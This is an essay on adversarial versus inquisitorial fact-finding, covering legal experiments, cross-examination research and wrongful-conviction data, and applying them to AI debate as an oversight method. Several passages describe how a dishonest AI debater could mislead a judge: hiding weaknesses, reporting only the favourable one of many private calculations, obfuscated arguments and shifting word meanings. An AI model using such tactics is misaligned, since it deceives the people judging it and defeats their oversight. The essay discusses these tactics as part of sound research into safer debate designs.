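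The experimenters told half the students, the partisans, to advance one man's interests, and made part of their pay depend on a favourable verdict. They told the other half, who were neutral, to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student knew whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The experimenters set the share of the evidence that favoured each student's side at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

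When only 25 per cent of the facts were favourable, partisans bought 26 facts on average and neutral lawyers bought 20, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant when the facts were balanced or favourable, although partisans with 75 per cent in their favour bought 18 facts and neutral lawyers bought 23. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral lawyers stop once they feel sure what happened, while partisans stop once they feel sure of winning. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that rewards for winning make both advocates search therefore seems to hold mainly for the losing advocate.

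The partisans sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side. The neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix of facts as they had found. Some students' supposed opponents had not been present, so Lind and colleagues matched students into pairs afterwards to see what a judge would receive from two lawyers together. For mixed pairs, the first percentage in each row of the table is the share of facts favouring the partisan's side. For two lawyers of the same kind in an uneven case, it is the share favouring the side with the weaker evidence.

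| Lawyers | Evidence found | Evidence presented | Distinct facts presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | About 50–50 | 19.8 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | About 25–75 | 19.9 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | About 50–50 | 18.8 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | About 36–64 | 18.1 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 | 20.3 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | About 33–67 | 20.3 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 | 19.3 |

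The small differences in the last column are not statistically significant. Opposing partisans therefore did not give the judge more facts, although defenders of adversarial procedure had expected them to. They did change the mix of facts when one side had the weaker evidence.

The averages show roughly how this happened. Among partisans who expected a partisan opponent, those with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of these, about 7, favoured their side. Those with the stronger case bought 17, and about 13 favoured their side. If each sends only the favourable facts, the weaker side supplies 7 of the 20 facts sent, or 35 per cent, close to the 36 per cent in the table.

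Lind and colleagues credit the weaker side's extra work. But the judge receives only one or two more facts for the weaker side, and about three fewer for the stronger side, than two neutral lawyers would send. The stronger side's decision to stop early seems to have mattered about as much as the weaker side's extra work.

### Correcting a bad sample or distorting a good one

Suppose the first witnesses the police find in the tavern are Zemp's friends. Two neutral lawyers would present this lopsided evidence as they found it. A partisan lawyer for Adams would keep looking, and might find customers who saw Zemp strike first. Lind and colleagues therefore suggest that adversarial procedure protects against sampling error, meaning evidence that happens to be unrepresentative of the facts of the case. They admit in a footnote that when the evidence is representative to begin with, the same procedure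 keeps the judge from seeing the full strength of the better case.

Which reading is right depends on what share of all the facts, found and unfound, favours the weaker side. The partisans' figure of 36 per cent is closer than the neutral lawyers' 25 per cent whenever the true share is above 30.5 per cent, halfway between the two. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the experimenters set the share that students found but didn't specify a full set of facts to compare it with.

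Bad luck alone would rarely justify so large a correction. If all true shares were equally likely beforehand, and a lawyer who drew 20 facts at random found 5 favourable ones, the best estimate of the true share would be

(5 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 27 per cent.

Presenting the evidence as 36–64 would be about right if most disputes were nearly balanced, or if the first search had favored one side because of bias rather than chance. For example, police who have made an arrest may look mainly for evidence against the person they arrested. The case for partisan lawyers is therefore stronger when the original investigation was biased than when it was merely small.

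The extra evidence may also make no difference to the verdict. Zywicki (2007), in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, notes that more investigation is wasted effort if a weak case still loses. Lind and colleagues did not measure whether a judge would decide differently on a 36–64 split than on a 25–75 split. They thought the tendency to help the weaker side would suit a legal system that demands overwhelming proof before reaching a verdict.

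In the mixed pairs, the partisan gained about 10 percentage points whatever the original evidence was like. Lind and colleagues saw a use for this in criminal courts that want to give the defendant a constant advantage. In AI debate it would be a problem, because the judge would receive an account that favours a debater who hides the weaknesses in its case over one who volunteers them.

### Lawyers who come to believe their own side

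Lind and colleagues were surprised that partisans who faced another partisan sent the judge slightly more facts that hurt their own side than partisans who faced a neutral lawyer did. Those facing another partisan may have wanted to win so badly that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. The questionnaires gave this explanation some support, because students who overestimated how much of the evidence was on their side also tended to send a less favourable selection.

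Later research suggests that this kind of misreading is common. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2019), Spamann randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased towards that side, and an attempt to correct the bias did not remove it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues more generally that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about their case.

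Most of the economic models assume that the parties know the strength of their evidence and decide how much to hide or exaggerate. An advocate who sincerely misjudges the evidence may turn down a fair settlement or fail to notice which of the opponent's points is most damaging. Such an advocate may also be harder for a judge to catch, because the advocate is not deliberately lying.

### Private facts and correlated facts

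In the Carolina experiments, nobody had a secret that would decide the case. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied such secrets in a multiyear series of experiments, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. They measured how often each procedure revealed hidden facts and how accurate the decisions were.

A referee decided each dispute between Mr Right, the party who should win, and Mr Wrong, the party who should lose. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, describe how the two versions differed. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled what information came out and how, and the referee stayed completely passive until the end. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the development of the facts, and the parties served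 only as witnesses with an interest in the result. This design meets two of Damaška's objections, since each dispute had a correct answer and the inquisitorial referee was active.

Mr Wrong knew something that would discredit his case. When Mr Right knew nothing about it (private information), inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr Right had a clue to what it was (correlated information), adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

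For example, suppose a garage sells a car knowing that the gearbox is failing. If the buyer has no idea what is wrong, the information is private, and the buyer doesn't know what to ask. A referee who can question both sides freely may do better, since a general question about repairs might bring out the truth. If the buyer has found a mechanic's note about the gearbox, the information is correlated. The buyer then has a reason to question the seller and a good idea what to ask about, while the referee doesn't have the note and has nothing to gain.

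Zywicki reads the experimental research differently. He cites the 1973 experiment by Lind and colleagues and writes that adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information. But the students in that experiment bought their facts from the experimenter, so the results show how hard advocates search, not how well they can extract a secret from an opponent. The result from Block and colleagues is better evidence on extracting secrets, and it counts against his claim.

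The distinction also helps explain why common-law courts need disclosure. If the garage has to hand over its repair records before trial, the buyer gets the clue, and a dispute that would have suited an inquisitorial judge now suits opposing advocates. Which procedure works better therefore depends partly on rules that apply before the hearing.

### Which case is AI debate?

Two copies of one AI model that read the same source are close to the correlated case. The honest debater has more than a clue, because it has seen everything the dishonest debater has seen and can interpret it equally well. If the result from Block and colleagues carries over, opposing advocates should do better in this setting than a judge who asks the questions.

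The resemblance disappears if one copy gets information that the other doesn't. Suppose each debater can run its own searches or calculations and show the judge only the results. A dishonest debater could try ten calculations and report the one that helps its case. The other nine would be private information, and the honest debater might not suspect they exist. Giving each debater the other's full record would work like disclosure and make their information correlated again.

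Two copies of a model have the same knowledge, but that doesn't help when neither can find the flaw in an argument. In the experiment, Mr Wrong knew the discrediting fact, and the difficulty was getting him to reveal it. With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater may be unable to find the flaw in its own argument, in which case it can't reveal it.

The inquisitorial version also suggests an alternative to AI debate that does not need a trustworthy AI magistrate. The referee knew less than the parties and had to question people who wanted to win. A human judge could likewise decide what to ask each AI system, instead of letting the systems choose what to argue about. The experiment suggests this might work better than debate when one system has information that the other cannot guess at.

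### When the decisive fact never comes out

Block and Parker's *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004) used part of the same data to examine what referees did when a hearing ended without revealing the fact that would settle the case. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate, contrary to Shin's model. The model had predicted that adversarial procedure would be more accurate when one party was better informed, because the judge could treat that party's silence as a sign of a bad case.

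Shin's mathematics may still be correct, but the referees did not reason as his model requires. Block and Parker had already reported this in a working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (2000). A judge who infers nothing from silence loses the advantage Shin described. Designers of AI debate should be cautious about schemes that depend on human judges noticing what a debater left out.

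Adversarial referees were also more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the disputed sum equally. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory had predicted that adversarial procedure would favour such middling outcomes. An equal split has the same average error as awarding the whole sum by coin toss. If a £100 stake belongs entirely to Mr Right, a split leaves him £50 short every time, while a coin toss leaves him £100 short half the time.

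When judges give probabilities, as in the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, a judge who can't tell which side is right can do better by staying in the middle. Under that experiment's scoring rule, a judge who stays at 50 per cent scores −1, while one who picks a side at random and gives it 90 per cent averages about −1.7. A tendency to choose the middle would therefore do less harm in such a debate than in a criminal trial, where the jury has to convict or acquit.

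### Satisfaction, spending and deterrence

People's impressions of a procedure are a poor guide to its accuracy. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice adversarial procedure had produced depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not. A litigant's opinion of an adversarial trial may therefore be better evidence of who won than of whether the decision was correct.

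Guerra and colleagues measured what each procedure costs and how it affects behaviour before a dispute reaches court. In their experiment, 234 students in Lausanne played a game about medical negligence. A doctor could pay between 20 and 90 units to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. An injured patient could sue for 100 units. In one version of the game, they could try to settle before trial. At trial, both sides chose how much to spend, and a computer determined the winner by comparing the amounts.

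The computer gave a head start to the side that deserved to win, which was the doctor if the doctor had been careful and the patient if not. In the adversarial version the head start was 20 units, so a careless doctor had to outspend the patient by at least 20 to win. In the inquisitorial version it was 70 units, to represent a judge who gathers more of the evidence.

Without the option to settle, each side spent an average of 53 units in adversarial trials and 41 in inquisitorial ones. The two sides in an adversarial trial together spent about 106 units on a dispute worth 100, which fits Tullock's prediction that litigants would spend about as much as was at stake. When settlement talks failed, average spending was higher, at 75 units a side in adversarial trials and 51 in inquisitorial ones.

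The two sides settled 51 per cent of adversarial cases and 43.5 per cent of inquisitorial ones, perhaps to avoid the expense of an adversarial trial. When they could not settle, doctors were careful 45 per cent of the time in the adversarial game and 56 per cent in the inquisitorial game, but this difference was not statistically significant once Guerra and colleagues controlled for how much being careful cost each doctor.

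The deserving side won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is no evidence of how well inquisitorial judges find the truth. The rules gave the deserving side, which the computer could always identify, a larger head start in that version. Because of that difference alone, careful doctors would have won 74.5 per cent of inquisitorial trials and 52 per cent of adversarial ones if everyone had followed the strategies that the model predicts.

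One result about verdicts did come from the players' own choices. The model predicts that patients with a weak case will spend more than those with a strong one, to overcome the doctor's head start. They actually spent less, which helped make the adversarial verdicts more accurate than predicted. AI debaters trained only to win might not hold back like this when their case is weak.

### The filmed event

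Damaška proposed a more direct test in 1975. The experimenters would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and then testify, and the experimenters could plant a false witness among them. The judges would hand in detailed findings, which the experimenters would check against the film.

In the inquisitorial trials, the judge would let each witness tell the story freely, then ask questions and confront witnesses who disagreed. In the adversarial trials, skilled lawyers would prepare the witnesses and cross-examine them before a passive judge. Some judges in each group would first watch other clips designed to give them preconceptions about what had happened. The experiment would show whether an active but biased judge does better or worse than a passive one with the same bias.

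None of the experiments did this. Block and colleagues came closest, but the experimenters gave participants the hidden information, so participants did not have to remember an event. The results don't show how much damage lawyers do when they prepare witnesses. Damaška thought this damage could be serious, because a witness may fill gaps in memory with whatever the lawyer seems to expect, and later sincerely remember it that way. None of the experiments compared professional trial lawyers with trained investigating judges on a case where the experimenters knew the truth, either. Damaška foresaw that this would be difficult in practice, because common-law countries have few judges who know how to lead an inquiry and continental countries have few lawyers who know how to cross-examine.

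He also admitted that his test favoured the continental view of a trial. It rewards precise findings about speeds, distances and traffic signals, whereas he thought common-law courts care more about judging a whole situation, in which facts and values are hard to separate. AI debate involves both kinds of question. Experimenters can check an answer about what happens in a story, as they could with the film, but they may not be able to check whether a plan is wise.

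## Does cross-examination expose false testimony?

Psychologists have carried out part of the test Damaška proposed. They let people witness an event, cross-examine them about it, and check their answers against what happened. The results bear on the old claim that hostile questioning exposes false testimony in common-law trials.

A lawyer cross-examining the other side's witness looks for bias, gaps, errors and lies, and tries to get the witness to agree to facts that help the client. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne describe the usual technique in *Disorder in the courtroom* (2012). Lawyers avoid open questions because an unrestricted answer may hurt their case. They ask leading questions, which suggest the answer they want, and jump between topics so that the witness can't see where the questions are going.

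### Wigmore's engine and Langbein's reply

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The US Supreme Court cited his remark in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), when it treated cross-examination as an adequate test of eyewitness identifications.

In 1985 the legal historian John Langbein called Wigmore's praise of cross-examination "nothing more than an article of faith". Langbein preferred German civil procedure, which he thought "calls into question fundamental premises" of the American system (quoted in Bryant, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*). Wigmore himself warned, soon after the famous line, that a cross-examiner "may make the truth appear like falsehood", as Fluet and Lanzi (2026) point out in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*.

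### Children who visited a police station

In 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, using questions modeled on real trial transcripts. The interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that it had never happened and that someone had told the child to say it had.

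Of these children, 85 per cent changed at least one answer and 33 per cent changed every answer. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake. Their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, even among the children who had answered everything correctly the first time.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better than younger children when Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43 per cent of their right answers, and their accuracy fell considerably.

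Accuracy can fall in this way when most of the first answers are right. If a witness starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and changes 43 per cent of them, about 39 become wrong. Correcting all 10 mistakes would still leave only 61 right answers. More generally, suppose a share *r* of the first answers is right, and the questioning overturns a share *h* of the right answers and corrects a share *k* of the wrong ones. Accuracy improves only if

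(1 − *r*)*k* > *rh*.

When *h* is 43 per cent, a witness's accuracy can improve only if it starts below 70 per cent, even if the questioning corrects every mistake. Such questioning can therefore improve the answers of a witness who is often wrong, but a court doesn't know beforehand which witnesses those are.

Zajac and colleagues also review experiments on why the children changed their answers. In one, some children were asked the original questions again instead of being cross-examined. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times more after cross-examination. In another, children did just as badly when cross-examined one to three days after the first interview as they did eight months after it, so forgetting can't be the main cause. A week after the cross-examination, someone who had been with the children at the original event asked them the original questions again, and their accuracy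 returned to its earlier level. Apparently they still remembered what had happened but had given in to the questioner.

### Adults, and witnesses who start out wrong

Adults also change their evidence under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), people watched a video of a mock crime, and a trainee barrister cross-examined them about four weeks later. The barrister knew of four points on which a change in their evidence would help the client, and 73 per cent of the witnesses changed their evidence on at least one. They altered both right and wrong answers, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26 per cent.

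A later online experiment found less harm. Its 151 adult participants answered 20 questions about a mock theft, then answered questions in the style of a cross-examination three to five days later. They changed 53 per cent of their wrong answers and 32 per cent of their right ones. Accuracy fell because about three-quarters of the first answers had been right, but it also fell in a comparison group that was asked only plain questions. Leading questions did no measurable harm, but questions containing "not" did, probably because people misunderstood them. However, these witnesses were typing at a computer, with no barrister pressing them to change their minds.

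Nearly all of this research is about people who were trying to tell the truth, but Wigmore's claim also covers liars. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey note that physical evidence is rare when a child alleges sexual abuse, so courts often depend on procedures such as cross-examination to detect a false allegation.

One small experiment came closer to that situation. Interviewers repeatedly questioned children aged three to five in a way that gave some of them false beliefs about a harmless event. Three months later, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 of the children without a script. Many who had held false beliefs answered accurately under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. The children believed what they were saying, so the experiment does not show how a deliberate liar would respond.

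### What the jury learns

Cross-examination may help jurors even if it makes a witness's answers less accurate, provided they can tell whether the witness is correcting a mistake or giving in to the questioner. Mock jurors who watched videos of child witnesses in Turtle and Wells (1988) found cross-examination more useful for working out what had happened than the friendly questioning before it, even though the witnesses had been less accurate under cross-examination.

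Zajac and Hayne found in 2012 that mock jurors also considered how a lawyer had questioned a child. Fewer jurors convicted when the child withdrew an allegation of abuse after questions suited to her age, but the conviction rate did not drop significantly when she withdrew it after unsuitable questions. This finding is the best support for Wigmore's view in the research on children, although Zajac and colleagues think much more research is needed on whether cross-examination helps jurors.

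### When the questioner wants the witness to fail

Fluet and Lanzi built a model in which hostile questioning can lead to worse verdicts even if the judge reasons perfectly. The plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, and the defendant each search for evidence, which they can hide but not forge.

In their worked example, each side is equally likely to be in the right. There is always one piece of evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and half the time there is also a second, conclusive piece. A plaintiff who finds that the first piece helps and the second hurts will show only the first. Unless the defendant has found the second piece, the judge can't tell this plaintiff from an honest one who has only the first piece.

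The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines the plaintiff to suggest that evidence is missing. Plaintiffs who hid evidence are more likely to look evasive, but some honest ones do too. Harsher questions make more of both look evasive. The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to look evasive, and will make the questions harsher until evasiveness is only just enough to turn the judge against the plaintiff.

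At that point, 44 per cent of honest plaintiffs fail, along with 85 per cent of those who hid evidence. In 1,000 cases where the plaintiff has found the evidence, these figures imply that about 154 plaintiffs fail, 77 of whom deserve to win. The judge rules against all of them, which corrects 77 errors but creates 77 new ones.

Re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, limits how harsh the cross-examiner can be. If the cross-examiner cuts a witness off before an explanation, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask for it afterwards. Questions that mostly trip up honest witnesses no longer work, so the cross-examiner chooses better ones. In 1,000 such cases, about 36 plaintiffs now fail, of whom 28 deserve to lose and 8 deserve to win.

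| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant's chance of finding the evidence | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
| Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

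Cross-examination alone makes decisions worse, instead of merely exchanging one kind of error for another, because both sides search less for evidence, as the first two rows show. The defendant searches less because a lawyer may be able to discredit the plaintiff without opposing evidence. The plaintiff searches less because good evidence is now less likely to win the case. Re-examination reduces both effects but doesn't remove them. Fluet and Lanzi also tried a different range of possible questions, which made it easier to arouse suspicion than to dispel it. Decisions were then correct 76.8 per cent of the time without questioning, 71.7 per cent with cross-examination alone, and 76.0 per cent when re-examination was added.

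Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should allow cross-examination only if it also allows re-examination or some substitute, such as questions from the judge. In their model, a neutral judge who could ask the same questions would bring out as much information as the two lawyers together. This weakens the claim that finding the truth requires hostile questioning, though a real judge may not know what to ask.

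The prospect of hostile questions may also keep truthful people from coming forward. In a dispute over how American colleges should hear allegations of sexual assault, opponents of cross-examination argued that it would discourage reporting, while supporters stressed the accused student's right to a fair process. Zajac and colleagues cite interviews in which many children who had testified about sexual offences said they would not report one again.

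In the model, witnesses answer each question truthfully, but the children at the police station often did not. Their recovery a week later suggests that re-examination could repair some of the damage. But the person who questioned them then had been with them at the original event, and the cross-examiner was absent. Zajac and colleagues observed from trial transcripts that lawyers sometimes don't re-examine a child even after the child has withdrawn part of their evidence.

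### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Researchers at OpenAI had a different problem when they tested debate with human debaters in 2019, because dishonest debaters avoided committing themselves to anything. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges found confusing. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. When the researchers made each round focus on a single claim, the dishonest debaters started shifting the meanings of their words.

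One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two ways:

- If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill.
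- If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

The argument fails under either meaning. But the debater can switch to whichever meaning protects the step being challenged, and the opponent has only 250 characters to explain the switch.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent, restored to the point when the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy hasn't seen the later argument, so it can't base its answer on which meaning of the statement turned out to be useful. The debater can put the same question to several copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge one of the answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

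In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually answer "only the ice", the debater attacks the claim that the water spills. If they usually answer "both", the debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the answers vary, the judge can see the contradiction.

In theory, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a solution may be far too long for the judge to read, but the copies prevent the opponent from switching between versions of it. The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer.

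A court cannot return a witness to an earlier state of mind. Lawyers can compare testimony with an earlier sworn statement, and judges can keep witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify. But a sworn statement covers only the questions someone thought to ask at the time, while an earlier copy of an AI debater can answer questions nobody thought of until later. Human debaters could only imitate this use of earlier copies. One method was to go back to an earlier round, have the debater commit to an answer, and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues also designed, but did not test, a version in which a teammate waits outside the room and later answers from the debater's notes.

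Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in their own debates, but they tested rules informally, without a controlled comparison. Their cross-examination rule also lets a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge only the most damaging answer. An honest debater that words a difficult point differently each time might then look inconsistent, much like the honest plaintiffs who fail in Fluet and Lanzi's model. Letting that debater show the judge its other answers would partly serve the purpose of re-examination.

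Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater would want to give answers that its own copies can match but its opponent, also a copy, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They suspect the game has no equilibrium. The rule also doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments, because consistent answers don't reveal where the flaw is.

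## What do wrongful convictions show about testing evidence by contest?

Psychologists who study cross-examination can check a witness's answers against a film of the event, but a real court's mistakes come to light only when somebody reopens the case and finds new evidence. In the United States, DNA tests and other new evidence of innocence have led to more than 3,600 exonerations, or official clearings of convicted people, since 1989. Researchers can study each one to see how the defence failed to prevent the error.

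### Counting errors that nobody noticed

In 1923 the American judge Learned Hand called the conviction of an innocent man "an unreal dream". In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that American criminal convictions had an error rate of 0.027 per cent. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues call that claim "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014). Scalia's figure is the number of known exonerations, almost all in murder and rape cases, divided by the number of all felony convictions, most of which nobody has re-examined.

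Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because most of the errors in those convictions would probably have been noticed. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of American prison sentences but produced about 12 per cent of the known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. If a court reduces the sentence to life in prison, most of this attention stops. Prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who remained.

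American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and legal proceedings that began by the end of 2004 cleared 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent. That share understates the error rate because many of the prisoners had arrived on death row only recently, and more than a third had already moved to ordinary prisons, where few people were still looking into their cases.

A simplified example shows how to correct for this. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Over ten years they exonerate 10, and at the end of the decade they reduce the sentences of 490 others. They then exonerate 10 of the remaining 500 over the next ten years. In total they have cleared 2 per cent of the original group. But for someone still on death row, the chance of exoneration was 1 per cent in the first decade and 2 per cent in the second. A prisoner who stayed for both decades would have had a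 chance of

1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3 per cent.

Medical researchers use the same method, called survival analysis, when patients drop out of a study. Gross and colleagues applied it to the real dates and found that a prisoner who stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years had a 4.1 per cent chance of exoneration, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been as likely to be exonerated, had they stayed, as those who did stay. Gross and colleagues doubt this. Courts take the most care just before an execution, so prisoners who are executed are probably less likely to be innocent than the rest. Judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt sometimes reduce the sentence, so prisoners whose sentences are reduced are probably more likely to be innocent.

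To see how much this matters, Gross and colleagues estimated what happens to a condemned prisoner within 21.4 years. The chance of exoneration on death row is 2.2 per cent, of execution 23.8 per cent, and of a reduced sentence 48.3 per cent. Suppose the courts would never have cleared any of the people they executed, and that those with reduced sentences were 1.77 times as likely as the average prisoner to win exoneration had they stayed. The total is then

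2.2 + (0 × 0.238) + (1.77 × 2.2 × 0.483) ≈ 4.1 per cent,

the same as before. Gross and colleagues think 2 is a reasonable multiplier, which would make the total slightly higher.

Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 per cent. But 216 prisoners had spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being cleared, and the method treats all of them as guilty. Gross and colleagues therefore call the estimate conservative. They don't extend it to other crimes, because police and prosecutors may pursue a killing on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary.

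### Stored DNA and prisoners' own reports

Other researchers have looked for wrongful convictions without waiting for a court to recognise them. John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute (2012) reported the results of DNA tests on biological samples that a Virginia state laboratory had kept in case files from the 1970s and 1980s, before such testing existed. In Pennsylvania, Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway (2019) asked newly admitted prisoners, anonymously, whether they had committed the crime they were convicted of. An earlier estimate by the law professor Michael Risinger, which Gross and colleagues cite, used DNA exonerations in a narrow group of death sentences.

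| Sign of an error | Convictions covered | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exoneration under threat of execution | Death sentences, 1973–2004 | 4.1% |
| DNA exoneration, adjusted for missing samples | Death sentences for murders that included rape, 1982–89 | 3.3% |
| Stored DNA that did not match the convicted person | Virginia homicides and sexual assaults | 5%, or 8–15% for sexual assaults alone |
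| Prisoners' own reports | New prisoners in Pennsylvania, all crimes | 6% |

The Virginia rate for sexual assault is the highest, partly because those trials took place before laboratories could compare DNA. Many of the juries had little more than a victim's identification of a stranger. DNA testing would now usually reveal a mistaken identification before trial. A mismatch doesn't always prove innocence, though, since the sample may have come from a consensual partner. The range of 8 to 15 per cent is wide largely because tests on many old samples were inconclusive.

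Prisoners have a reason to deny their guilt, even anonymously, and some may believe that what they did was legal. In the Pennsylvania survey, the share claiming innocence ranged from about 2 per cent for drunk driving to about 40 per cent for rape, where the accused often admits the act but disputes consent. But the survey also reached people convicted of ordinary crimes, whose cases no innocence organisation would take up.

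Risinger's 3.3 per cent rests on only 11 exonerations. The four figures are closer together than one would expect given their methods, but they cover different crimes, decades and standards of proof, so their agreement may be partly luck. All four are more than a hundred times Scalia's figure.

### The known causes

Three American universities run the National Registry of Exonerations, which records what went wrong in each case. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 exonerations. Many of the convictions had several causes, so the percentages for each cause add up to more than 100.

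| Contributing factor, 2024 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 106 | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 104 | 71% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 48 | 33% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 | 29% |
| Mistaken identification | 38 | 26% |
| False confession | 22 | 15% |

By April 2026 the Registry had found 97 exonerations from 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, though it expects to find more. Misleading forensic evidence played a part in 39 of the 97 (40 per cent), according to extracts that the journalist Harold Levy published in *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). Another of his posts, *National Registry* (2026), puts the number involving official misconduct at 70 (72 per cent).

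Much of the misconduct consisted of hiding evidence. Prosecutors or police officers withheld evidence pointing to innocence from the defence in 95 of the 2024 cases and 55 of the 2025 cases. The Supreme Court has required prosecutors to disclose important evidence of this kind since 1963, so these cases involve broken rules as well as a motive to win.

In one wrongful conviction, Sandra Hemme falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri in 1980 and pleaded guilty. The prosecution did not disclose evidence in her favour, and her lawyer did not look into her history of mental illness, which would have cast doubt on the confession. She spent more than 43 years in prison.

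Not everyone accepts that an exonerated person is innocent. Elvis Brooks left prison in Louisiana after 42 years, when a prosecutor admitted not handing over key fingerprint evidence. Webster (2026) reports in *He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned* that the state's attorney general still says Brooks is guilty. She has opposed all but one of 23 compensation claims by people whose convictions the courts had vacated.

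### What did the opposing advocate do?

The Registry's list of causes doesn't show whether the defence challenged the false evidence. The law professor Brandon Garrett began to study this in *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008), which covers the first 200 people whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. He found that 191 of them had gone to trial, most for rape. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 158 of the 200, and nearly all these witnesses were strangers to the accused. In 56 cases the victim's identification was the central evidence.

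A sincere but mistaken victim is hard to cross-examine. There is no lie to expose and usually no motive to reveal, and the witness may be completely confident. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012) cites an experiment in which warning prosecution witnesses about a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Garrett's data don't record how well lawyers questioned the mistaken witnesses, so they can't show whether better cross-examination would have changed the verdicts.

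Forensic evidence leaves a clearer record, because an expert gives reasons that other experts can check. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA later cleared. They found invalid testimony in 82 of these trials (60 per cent), meaning conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them.

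Some of this testimony would have been easy to challenge. Suppose the police find group O blood at the scene, and the defendant, like about 40 per cent of people, has the same group. If the other evidence leaves ten equally likely suspects, the match raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's from 10 per cent to only about 22 per cent. An analyst who calls the match strong evidence of guilt is wrong, and a lawyer could show this by asking how many people share the group.

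Defence lawyers seldom cross-examined analysts about invalid testimony or hired experts of their own, according to a summary of the study by the Death Penalty Information Center, an American research organisation. Such testimony came from 72 analysts, from 52 laboratories and other employers, so the fault did not lie with a few rogue analysts. Garrett and Neufeld add that even when a defence lawyer did object, judges seldom did anything about it.

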